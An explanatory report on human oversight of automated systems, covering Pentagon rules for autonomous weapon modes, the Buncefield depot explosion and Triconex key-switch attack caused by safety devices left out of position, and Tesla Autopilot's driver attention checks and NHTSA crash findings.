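Whether a weapon needs review therefore depends on which modes it has and how the department intends to use it, not on which mode a crew selects. An attack drone with an autonomous mode needs approval from top Pentagon officials even if nobody ever uses that mode. A ship's defensive gun could stay in automatic mode for a whole deployment without that approval.

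However, the definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator selects. A drone fits both definitions if its software can select and engage targets by itself but its users must approve each target. Just Security notes that some weapons are capable of full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A programme office could argue that such a drone needs no review because none of its modes is intended to be autonomous.

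The directive partly closes this gap by restricting commanders. They must use a weapon as it was approved, either as autonomous or as semi-autonomous, and they need specific approval before using or modifying it in a way the exemptions don't cover. A commander who wanted to let that drone choose its own targets in an attack would need that approval first. But this safeguard is an instruction, like the early guidance against Patriot units using automatic mode.

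The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, when commanders are most likely to want an autonomous mode and have the least time to test it.

### When software adds a mode

A software update can add a new mode without visibly changing the weapon. The directive deals with this through "operating states", its term for variables that describe the system's status. After a weapon's first round of operational testing, testers must check new software for new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can then order extra tests of how the weapon behaves in each new or revised state.

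The director can also require tests of the whole system if an update alters the "state transition matrix", which lists the states the system can move to from each state. These tests matter because a transition between states can be dangerous even if every state works as designed. The shot at the F/A-18 followed a transition from standby to ready. A tester who had tried that transition with a target on the screen would have seen the problem.

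But commanders had set up the standby arrangement without changing the software, so a test triggered by new code would have missed it. For weapons that go through senior review, the directive also requires monitoring for changes in how people use them, but Patriot would probably be exempt from that review because its role is defensive.

A weapon can need more testing without needing a new senior review. Adding an autonomous mode for the first time requires a review unless the intended use is exempt. If a weapon already has approval, officials must decide whether its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures now "substantially differ" from what they approved, and the directive sets no numerical threshold for this. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service or agency concerned asks. A series of small updates could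 therefore make a weapon very different from the version officials examined, even if no single update seemed substantial.

### What operators must see and know

The directive's rules on displays address mode error almost directly. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they must take and which the system will take. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that met the first requirement might have shown the tactical director in 2003 that the next ready launcher would fire.

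The armed services must also certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and the procedures for using it. They must review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. These requirements are close to what Hawley wanted for Patriot crews, and partly reflect the view that people matter as much as settings. But the directive sets no minimum training hours or pass mark.

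The directive also has no rule on defaults. A weapon could start up in automatic mode, or return to it after a restart, and still comply if the display made this clear and the crew had trained for it. It calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, but does not specifically require a record of mode changes, which anyone checking a claim of human control would need.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

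The 2023 revision changed little. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and the working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Section 1061 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons and notification of waivers under the directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep lethal force under human authority.

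President Trump ordered a larger change on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), in which the Chinese news agency Xinhua relays reporting by The Washington Post.

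The memorandum gives some idea of what the update may contain. It says AI systems must be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Veto control would meet that definition, and so might a system that people could correct only after it had fired. The memorandum also says companies must not be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would limit a maker's power to lock off a weapon's autonomous mode once the weapon is in service. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI use.

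American diplomats have meanwhile resisted similar rules abroad. According to the Xinhua report, they and Russian diplomats pushed through deep cuts to a draft text on autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026. The deleted passages would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Several resembled parts of the 2023 directive. The cuts may mean that the Pentagon plans to loosen its own rules, but governments often reject treaty requirements that they already follow at home.

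A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

### How makers describe their weapons

Buyers often start with the maker's description when working out which class a weapon belongs to. Just Security warns that contractors often use whatever terms win contracts, and gives an example of one product whose descriptions suggest different kinds of control.

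The Altius 600 and 700 are drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. When linked by the company's software, they can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril describes this as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". It has also marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", which suggests veto control. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which is approval control. These descriptions could all fit a drone that can carry out the whole mission alone but has a setting that makes it wait for the operator's decision. A buyer would need to know whether the software enforces the wait or only the operating procedure requires it, and who can change the setting.

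It can be hard to establish afterwards which mode a weapon was in, as with the Kargu-2, an attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. STM says that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said it had been used in Libya against supply convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. An operator may have selected the targets before the link was lost, so the missing link does not prove that the drone chose them. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another attack drone, could lose contact with the operator and keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected.

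The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

### When human control becomes "meaningless"

Militaries have far more experience with optional automatic modes in air defence than in attack drones. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, published by the University of Southern Denmark with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. They also examined four kinds of system involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft: Patriot, and those that brought down the airliners Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

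The title of Bode and Watts's paper refers to two ways human control can lose meaning. First, a system may work so fast, on tasks so complex, and demand so much of its operators that they cannot deliberate about a particular target. Second, each time a military hands another task to the machine, the operator's role shrinks a little, from active control to passive supervision. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces gradually come to treat this reduced role as normal, although no government announced it as policy.

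The first meaning fits the loss of the Tornado well. The second is harder to establish. The catalogue can show which tasks militaries have given to machines, but four kinds of system chosen because they failed cannot show how often operators elsewhere caught mistakes. Patriot's history is also partly evidence against the second meaning, because Weapon Safe required explicit consent again. Bode and Watts acknowledge that experts' warnings led to some tactical changes in how militaries operate these systems, but see no deeper rethinking of whether to keep adding automation.

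Bode and Watts propose that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can scrutinise the system's choices instead of trusting them too much. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts consider training necessary but not sufficient, and say that operators who lack these conditions are unintentionally "set up to fail". They want international law to make the three conditions binding. They also support a treaty on autonomous weapons, which is relevant when weighing their proposal.

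### Limits set in advance

Defenders of automatic modes reply that some attacks leave no time for approval. If twenty missiles approach a ship at once, an operator who must approve each shot may still be approving them when the first missile hits. On this view, people exercise control earlier, by deciding where the automatic mode may operate, for how long and against what. The extreme altitude at which Safeguard worked was one such limit.

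A simple estimate shows how such limits work. Suppose that *r* friendly aircraft pass through the permitted area each hour, the weapon stays in automatic mode for *T* hours, and it wrongly engages each aircraft with probability *e*. Then

expected mistakes = *r* × *T* × *e*

A smaller area lowers *r*, a shorter period lowers *T*, and a narrower definition of the target should lower *e*. With 20 friendly aircraft an hour and an error rate of one in 10,000, a weapon left in automatic mode for 30 days would make 1.4 mistakes on average. If the crew used automatic mode only during ten hours of missile warnings, the average would fall to 0.02, but the defence would be slower against a missile that arrived without warning. A commander who sets these limits may do more to prevent mistakes than an operator who has ten seconds to veto an attack.

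But commanders can set sensible limits only if they know roughly how busy the area is and how often the software errs.

The directive requires every weapon it covers to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, or else to stop or seek further input from the operator. These advance limits do not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous, because the operator still has not selected the targets. But the exemption for defending bases and ships amounts to advance limits on place, target and type of attack, combined with a veto. Bode and Watts dispute that such limits are enough, and consider the operator's role at the moment of use decisive. Taken strictly, their requirement that operators be able to scrutinise the machine's choices would rule out automatic fire against a missile seconds away, which is the use the exemption exists to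 permit.

The argument for advance limits is weaker when the area is the only limit. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), ten Ukrainian drones that used AI to identify targets attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. A person chose the field and the moment of launch, and so had real control over where the killing happened. But nobody decided whether each individual in the field was a lawful target, and nobody could have responded if one of them had tried to surrender. Under the US definitions, "everything in a field" does not count as a specific target group, so an equivalent US weapon would be autonomous and its use would not be exempt.

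Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and approved an attack on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should help people judge these situations but should not make the final decision. The episode also shows that requiring human approval can fail even with elite soldiers and several sources of information. Ramos describes the sky as orderly enough to make identification straightforward, which does not fit Patriot's record in Iraq.

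## Two plant safety devices left out of their working position: Buncefield and Triconex

Oil depots and chemical plants more often have trouble with automatic protection that fails to act than with automatic functions that might act too readily, which rules on autonomous weapons try to restrain. A shut-off switch may not be needed for years, until a tank starts to overfill. If a technician has left the switch disabled, the plant runs as usual until then and nobody notices.

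A safety device was left out of its working position at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, where petrol overflowed from a tank and its vapour exploded. At a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017, attackers could tamper with Triconex safety controllers partly because someone had left a key in the wrong position. Both devices had a position that staff needed for maintenance, and neither returned to its working position by itself.

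### The switch on Tank 912

Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom. Tank 912 belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron, and Total's employees ran the site. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in England and Wales, published the main account of what went wrong, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials.

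The tank had two separate instruments for measuring its fuel level. An automatic gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room, with alarms at three heights. The independent high-level switch was above the highest alarm. If the fuel reached it, the switch was meant to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

A lid floated on the petrol inside the tank. If the petrol reached the danger level, the lid would lift a weight hanging from the switch, which would raise a magnet and trigger the shutdown. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, fitted a test lever so that technicians could check the switch without overfilling the tank. Raising the lever lifted the magnet and set off the alarm. Afterwards the technician was supposed to return the lever to its horizontal working position.

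The lever could also go down. TAV sold the same design for detecting low levels, and technicians tested that version by pushing the lever down. On a high-level switch like the one on Tank 912, the lower position had no use, and it disabled the switch because the magnet could no longer rise far enough to trigger it.

Only a padlock held the lever horizontal. Without it, the lever could stay down after a test or drop under the weight of the mechanism. TAV's earlier model had a small plate that rested in a notch, so on that model the padlock only added security. In 1996 TAV replaced the plate with a larger lever that had no notch to rest in, so the switch depended on the padlock to work.

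TAV's instructions did say to relock the lever after each test, but TAV still described the padlock as a security measure and did not explain that the switch could fail without it. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that ordered the switch and installed it in July 2004, apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. The site's staff did not know that it mattered either. DNV GL (2016), a risk-management company, wrote that TAV needed to pass on both the instruction to replace the padlock and the reason for it, which was to stop the lever from falling. Without the reason, a technician may sensibly leave the padlock off at a guarded site, thinking it is only there to keep intruders out.

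The regulators blamed companies throughout the supply chain. TAV should have asked what the switch was for, and Motherwell's experienced staff should have found out how it worked. HOSL's own safety report called for a formal review whenever someone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for this switch.

### The night of 10 December 2005

Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 6.50 pm on a Saturday. At 3.05 am the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing a level below all three alarms as the tank filled. The supervisors were used to waiting for alarms and did not intervene. The high-level switch did not respond either, and at 5.37 am petrol started to spill from vents in the roof.

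By then, the tank had been filling for two and a half hours while the reading stayed frozen. The pipeline's flow rate was 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank in that time, nearly a quarter of its capacity.

There was no wind, and a white cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Passers-by and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and warned the staff. At 6.01 am someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped.

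Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The regulators thought there could have been more casualties if the neighbouring industrial estate had not been quiet early on a Sunday. The fire, the largest in peacetime Britain, engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked through the walls meant to contain spills and reached the chalk aquifer under the site. The aquifer supplies drinking water, but the pollution close to the site did not affect those supplies.

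In 2010 a court sentenced five companies. It had found HOSL guilty of failing to take all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident, and TAV and Motherwell guilty of failing to protect the public. Total and British Pipeline Agency, which ran a neighbouring part of the depot, pleaded guilty to safety and pollution offences. The court fined TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each and the other three far more. *Buncefield response*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the fines and costs at almost £10 million, but the amounts in the regulators' report add up to about £8.4 million. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency more than cost cutting.

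### The other causes at Buncefield

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. Staff recorded only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

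The control room display made a stuck gauge easy to miss. One screen served all the tanks and could fully show only one at a time. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows for other tanks. The screen also showed a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves, but it had never been connected, and several supervisors did not know that.

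Supervisors also had little control over the supply. The site controlled one of its three pipelines, and people elsewhere controlled the other two, including the one filling Tank 912. Supervisors could not see the flow in those two lines, and they had to telephone another terminal or get someone to use a call point on the site next door to stop it in an emergency. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. They also believed that slowing these pipelines could bring a financial penalty.

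The amount of fuel passing through the terminal had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came after a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors worked twelve-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and with overtime they sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. They opposed hiring another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay. Handovers between shifts were short and unpaid, and on the night of the accident the supervisors seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

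Some staff had seen the danger. They kept a small alarm clock in the control room and sometimes used it to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. One supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Shortly before the accident, the operations manager offered to resign because of the pressure.

The position of the lever mattered in its own right, as did training, time and incentives. A rested supervisor with fewer tanks to watch might have wondered why the level in a filling tank had not moved for two and a half hours, but the switch was there in case nobody noticed. After the accident TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. If that pin had been in place in 2005, the switch would very probably have stopped the flow, even with the same tired crew and no padlock.

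The pin would not have fixed everything wrong with how the site treated these switches, because staff sometimes ran tanks they knew had no working switch. By early April 2004 they knew the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until Motherwell fitted a new switch in July. Tank 911, which was very busy, ran for at least nine months without a working switch.

### The Triconex key switch

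A chemical plant usually has one control system to run the process and a separate safety system to shut it down if something goes dangerously wrong. The safety system reads its own sensors and can close valves or stop equipment without an operator's approval. The Tricon is a controller for such systems, made by Triconex, formerly part of the British company Invensys and now part of the French company Schneider Electric. Its three main processors compare results and use the majority result, so a fault in one neither causes a needless shutdown nor prevents a necessary one.

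A key switch on the front sets the operating mode. Invensys' *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010), written to show that the controller met American nuclear guidance, describes four positions:

| Key position | What it permits |
|---|---|
| RUN | Normal operation. Connected computers can read data but not change anything, unless the plant's own program makes an exception |
| REMOTE | As RUN, but connected computers can also change those values that engineers have marked as changeable. They cannot load a new program |
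| PROGRAM | A connected computer can control the Tricon and load a new safety program |
| STOP | The safety program stops running |

Engineers must set the key to PROGRAM to install or revise the safety program. The plant can keep running with the key in that position, so nothing forces anybody to turn it back. Each of the three processors reads the key's position separately, which protects against a broken contact in the switch. This does not help if someone forgets to turn the key back, because all three processors then correctly read the position as PROGRAM.

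According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers used the TRITON malware against the plant's safety controllers in June and August 2017. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The FBI says only that the plant is in the Middle East, but SecurityWeek reported that a security firm thought it was probably in Saudi Arabia.

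TRITON was designed to give the attackers complete control of the safety system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the American assessment that a plant that is working correctly will keep working with a damaged safety system, but that also attacking the process itself could be very harmful. Bugs in TRITON caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the software.

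TRITON could take over a controller only if its key was in PROGRAM, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government team responsible for the security of industrial control systems. The attackers also needed access to the safety network. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the security company Dragos, argues that the attack would have failed if the key had been in RUN. Dragos sells security products and so has an interest in this claim, but the ICS-CERT advisory supports it. Even with the key in RUN, attackers could exploit flaws in the controller's network modules, according to Dragos's *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*.

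### What the maker wrote about PROGRAM

In its 2010 document, Invensys described RUN as the normal position and wrote that staff usually remove the key and store it somewhere secure. ICS-CERT later listed firmer instructions from the standard Triconex manuals, under which customers should keep every controller in a locked cabinet, never leave one in PROGRAM, and set operators' screens to show an alarm whenever the key is in that position.

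It is less clear whether the plant had those instructions in 2017. Elliott writes in a Schneider Electric white paper, *A practical guide to maximizing the resilience of your EcoStruxure Triconex Safety*, that security advice for users was added with version 11.1 of the Tricon. TRITON exploited weaknesses in versions 10.0 to 10.4. The manual that came with the plant's controllers may therefore have described RUN as the normal position and PROGRAM as the position for loading programs, without explicitly warning against leaving the key in PROGRAM.

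Either way, the controller did not enforce the advice. Invensys let a customer's program read the key's position and switch on a warning when it changed, but the customer had to write that part of the program. If nobody did, an operator in the control room had no reason to know that a key in a locked cabinet was in the wrong position. According to Dragos, before 2017 operations staff largely didn't know or think about these switches, and only automation engineers and technicians understood them.

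Neither the FBI nor ICS-CERT explains why the key was in PROGRAM. Since the attackers used TRITON in both June and August, the key was probably there for more than a single afternoon. An engineer who expects to make another change next week saves a trip to the cabinet by leaving the key in PROGRAM, and the plant runs the same either way.

### A missing reason and an unenforced instruction

At Buncefield, better documentation could have made a real difference. The technicians tested the switch regularly, so a sentence explaining the padlock, or a label beside the lever, would have reached them when they needed it. At the petrochemical plant, another sentence in the manual would probably have helped less, because anyone loading a program had to turn the key to PROGRAM and so presumably knew what that position was for. The plant lacked something to remind staff to turn the key back, or to alert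 the control room when they had not.

People also soon stop noticing a warning if it stays on for weeks because engineers are always in the middle of a change. Buncefield's supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the "high" alarm, and occasionally past the "high-high" alarm, because they were short of space. A pin that stops a lever from falling works whether or not anyone is paying attention. A controller cannot have an equivalent pin that permanently rules out PROGRAM mode, because engineers sometimes need it, but it could limit how long the mode stays on or require the engineer to hold the key in place.

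### How process plants control a bypass

Process plants have formal rules for bypassing a protective function during tests and repairs. They come mainly from IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. Elliott quotes several requirements from its 2016 edition. Plants must restrict access to test bypasses and to the system's operating mode. Engineers must install any bypass so that it doesn't also disable alarms or the manual shutdown. A plant may enable changes to data in the safety system only through a documented process with security checks.

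The standard also covers "forcing", which means fixing a signal in the controller at a chosen value, whatever the sensor reads. If the safety system stays in service, staff may do this only under written procedures and with restricted access, and the system must announce it or set off an alarm.

Plants often manage bypasses with a permit. An engineer asks to bypass a named function, and someone responsible for safety must authorise it. The permit lists when the bypass must end and how staff will protect the plant until then, perhaps by reading a second gauge every ten minutes. A light or message in the control room shows that the bypass is active. Staff also record who started it, why, and when they removed it, so that an auditor can check these details later. If the work takes longer than expected, the engineer has to ask again to extend the bypass.

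Schneider Electric states that training must cover how bypass switches work and when staff may use them. The company also points out that a separate key switch for each bypass needs its own wiring, documentation, testing and space. Plants may therefore be tempted to manage without a proper bypass or to move the function into software.

These rules would have helped with Tank 911, because a permit would have forced someone to decide, week after week, whether to keep filling a busy petrol tank without its high-level switch. They would have helped less with the lever on Tank 912, because nobody realised that its lower position was a bypass that needed to be authorised, timed and logged. The Triconex key is different because its PROGRAM position suspends the protection against changing the program. The shutdown function keeps working, and the controllers at the petrochemical plant still shut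 it down. IEC 61511's rule on changing data in the safety system addresses the risk of program changes, but a plant has to apply the rule to the key.

### What a proof test proves

Because a protective device can fail without anyone noticing, plants also test it at regular intervals. This is called a proof test. The HSE explains that engineers rate a rarely used protective system by its probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it will not work when needed. In the simplest case, hidden faults appear at a steady rate *λ* and a full test every *T* years finds and fixes them. A fault that appears between two tests will on average have been there for half the interval when the next test finds it, so

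probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT* ÷ 2

This leaves out what people do to the device. Let *b* be the share of time for which staff knowingly bypass it, and *q* the chance that a technician leaves it disabled after a test. As long as all the numbers are small,

probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT* ÷ 2 + *b* + *q*

The table shows how much people can affect a switch that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. Only the nine-month bypass comes from Buncefield, and the other figures are illustrative.

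| How the plant treats the switch | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Tests it once a year | 1% |
| Tests it every month | 0.08% |
| Tests it once a year, but bypasses it for nine months in ten years | about 8% |
| Tests it every month, but leaves it disabled after one test in 20 | about 5% |

One long bypass cancels most of the benefit of buying a reliable switch, so it is important to limit how long a bypass can last. Testing more often shortens the time a hidden fault can last, but it doesn't stop a technician from leaving the lever down. It may make matters worse if the switch was in its working position before the test.

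The procedure at Buncefield called for monthly tests of the alarms, though staff did not always complete them on time. The test also could not detect that the lever had been left in the disabled position, because the technician raised the lever to run the test. The alarm then sounded and the switch passed, even if it had been disabled for the previous month. When the technician let go of the lever, the switch could be disabled again. A better test would have recorded the lever's position before anyone touched it, and checked afterwards that it was locked horizontally. A proof test should therefore check the position in which staff leave a device, as well as whether the device works.

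Tank 912 had a gauge and a switch to protect against overfilling. If the gauge failed to warn of one dangerous filling in 100, and the switch independently failed just as often, both would fail together only once in 10,000. But with the lever down, the switch failed every time, so the chance of both failing rose to one in 100. The regulators found that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other, but managers never looked at the two problems together.

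### What changed afterwards

The HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told other companies to check their TAV switches. In June 2010 the HSE extended the warning to more models. Process Engineering's *Alert over Buncefield gauges* reported that the company Cynergy3 had provided revised instructions and labels for the switches. The new labels supplied the missing explanation, in addition to TAV's pin, which addressed the problem with the lever itself.

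The official investigation board also wanted tanks to have automatic overfill protection that did not rely on a person responding to an alarm, according to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*. Tank 912 already had an automatic switch separate from the gauge, so that requirement alone would not have prevented the accident. The board's other recommendation, that companies replace simple high-level switches with "fail-safe" sensors, was more relevant. These sensors are designed so that a fault leads to the safe state instead of going unnoticed.

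Version 11.3 of the Tricon, released in June 2018, fixed the weaknesses that TRITON exploited, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. Schneider Electric recommends moving to a newer model, the Tricon CX, which has more security features. The newer model still has the key, which Schneider Electric (2021) called a "write-protect keyswitch" in a notice describing two flaws that could make a module restart while the key was in PROGRAM.

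A plant also doesn't automatically get an alarm for the key's position. Elliott advises customers to program the controller to read the key's position and report it to the operator, and to keep the controller in RUN or REMOTE. The maker's advice is clear, but someone at the plant still has to carry it out. On older versions of two related controllers, the Trident and the Tri-GP, customers also had to create the key switch function themselves in software.

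The FBI recommends that staff change the key's position only through a formal procedure. It also advises plants to audit the physical keys regularly and to display an alarm whenever a controller is in PROGRAM. *Operating Mode Restriction*, guidance from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, suggests leaving the key in a position such as run or remote during normal operation, and removing it when nobody is using it.

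But these labels do not mean the same thing on every controller. On a Tricon, REMOTE does not allow anyone to load a new program. On a ControlLogix controller, the matching position has three possible modes, according to Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*. Turning the key to that position from RUN selects Remote Run, and turning it from PROG selects Remote Program. The key points the same way in both cases, so anyone inspecting a ControlLogix has to check the controller's actual mode as well as the key.

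## Tesla Autopilot: where it could be switched on and how it checked the driver

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which comes as standard on its new cars. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is supervised by private drivers, whereas the plants at Buncefield and in the Middle East had technicians to look after their safety devices. Tesla can also change the software in millions of cars remotely after selling them.

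Engineers class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, meaning it steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver constantly supervises it. The driver mostly has veto control, because the car keeps driving unless the driver steps in. A few functions need the driver's approval first. According to Tesla's Irish support page, the car changes lanes only after the driver uses the indicator. If the driver has turned on the traffic-light feature, the car slows even for a green light until the driver confirms that it is safe to continue.

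Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more advanced package. It is also a Level 2 system, but it turns, crosses junctions and changes lanes without the driver's confirmation.

### Where the car allows Autosteer

In the Autosteer section of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The company intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. It tells drivers not to use Autosteer in construction zones or where there may be cyclists or pedestrians.

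The software allows more than these instructions do. Autosteer still works on a residential street, but the car may limit its speed to 5 mph above the speed limit and display a message saying so. If the car can't detect the speed limit, it limits its cruising speed to 45 mph. Since the car can detect that it is on the wrong kind of road, Tesla could presumably have blocked Autosteer there, but it chose to enforce a maximum speed and leave the choice of road to the driver.

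Autosteer is off when the car is new, according to the Irish page. To turn it on, the driver has to find it in a menu and agree to keep both hands on the wheel and stay responsible for the car. But an owner who wants the feature will switch it on, probably in the first week. After that the default no longer protects the driver, because Autosteer is available on every trip.

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, from Tesla's 2026 Model Y manual for New Zealand, says that drivers can use FSD on any type of road, including city streets.

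### How the car checks for attention

Autosteer originally used the steering wheel to check whether the driver was supervising. A hand resting on the wheel slightly resists its movement, and a sensor measures this resistance as torque. If the car detects no hands for a while, a light flashes on the instrument panel and a message prompts the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The light then flashes faster and a chime sounds. If the driver repeatedly ignores the prompts, Autosteer shuts off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car turns on its warning lights and slows to a stop.

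Autopilot's hands-on-wheel check can show that a hand is near the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. Using the indicator or pressing a button on the wheel also counts as having hands on it.

Tesla later added a second check, which monitors the driver through a camera above the rear-view mirror. Teslarati, a news site about the company, reported in 2021 that Tesla had activated the camera. Older cars do not have it, so owners who have read the same instructions may face different checks.

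A driver who ignores every warning gets a strikeout. Since the 2023 recall, a driver who gets three or five strikeouts, depending on the car, loses Autosteer and FSD for a week. The car removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so a driver who got one every four days would never reach the limit.

Veto control gives the driver a chance to stop almost anything the car does, so coverage in the earlier formula is high. The attention check affects the detection rate. Because the check is a setting that acts on the person, it is hard to put Autopilot entirely on one side of the argument over whether settings or people determine oversight.

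### What the regulator found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 that began with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autosteer. By the end of August 2023, NHTSA staff had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, leaves 489 of these crashes out of the analysis. In most of them there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash had nothing to do with the concerns under investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

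| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip on a wet or slippery road and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left its lane | 111 |

All 13 fatal crashes in these groups were frontal ones, and they killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes (54%), including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds.

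Investigators had data on how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver did not steer or steered just as late. These drivers had met Tesla's driver engagement requirements at the time, so a driver could pass the car's attention check without paying enough attention to avoid a crash.

One of the fatal crashes also happened on a road that Autosteer was not meant for, since it had cross traffic and so was not a controlled-access highway. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. A software rule restricting Autosteer to its intended roads might also have prevented the crash.

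The 82% figure shows that inattention was common among Autopilot drivers who crashed, which was enough for NHTSA to judge the attention check too weak. It does not measure how often Autopilot drivers miss hazards, because those who braked in time mostly did not crash and so were not in the sample.

The 111 crashes after an unintended override involved a mode error. Turning the wheel hard enough cancels Autosteer, but under the original settings cruise control stays on, so the car holds its speed while nobody steers. A chime sounds and an icon changes, but a driver who misses both may think the car is still following the lane. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes closely and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

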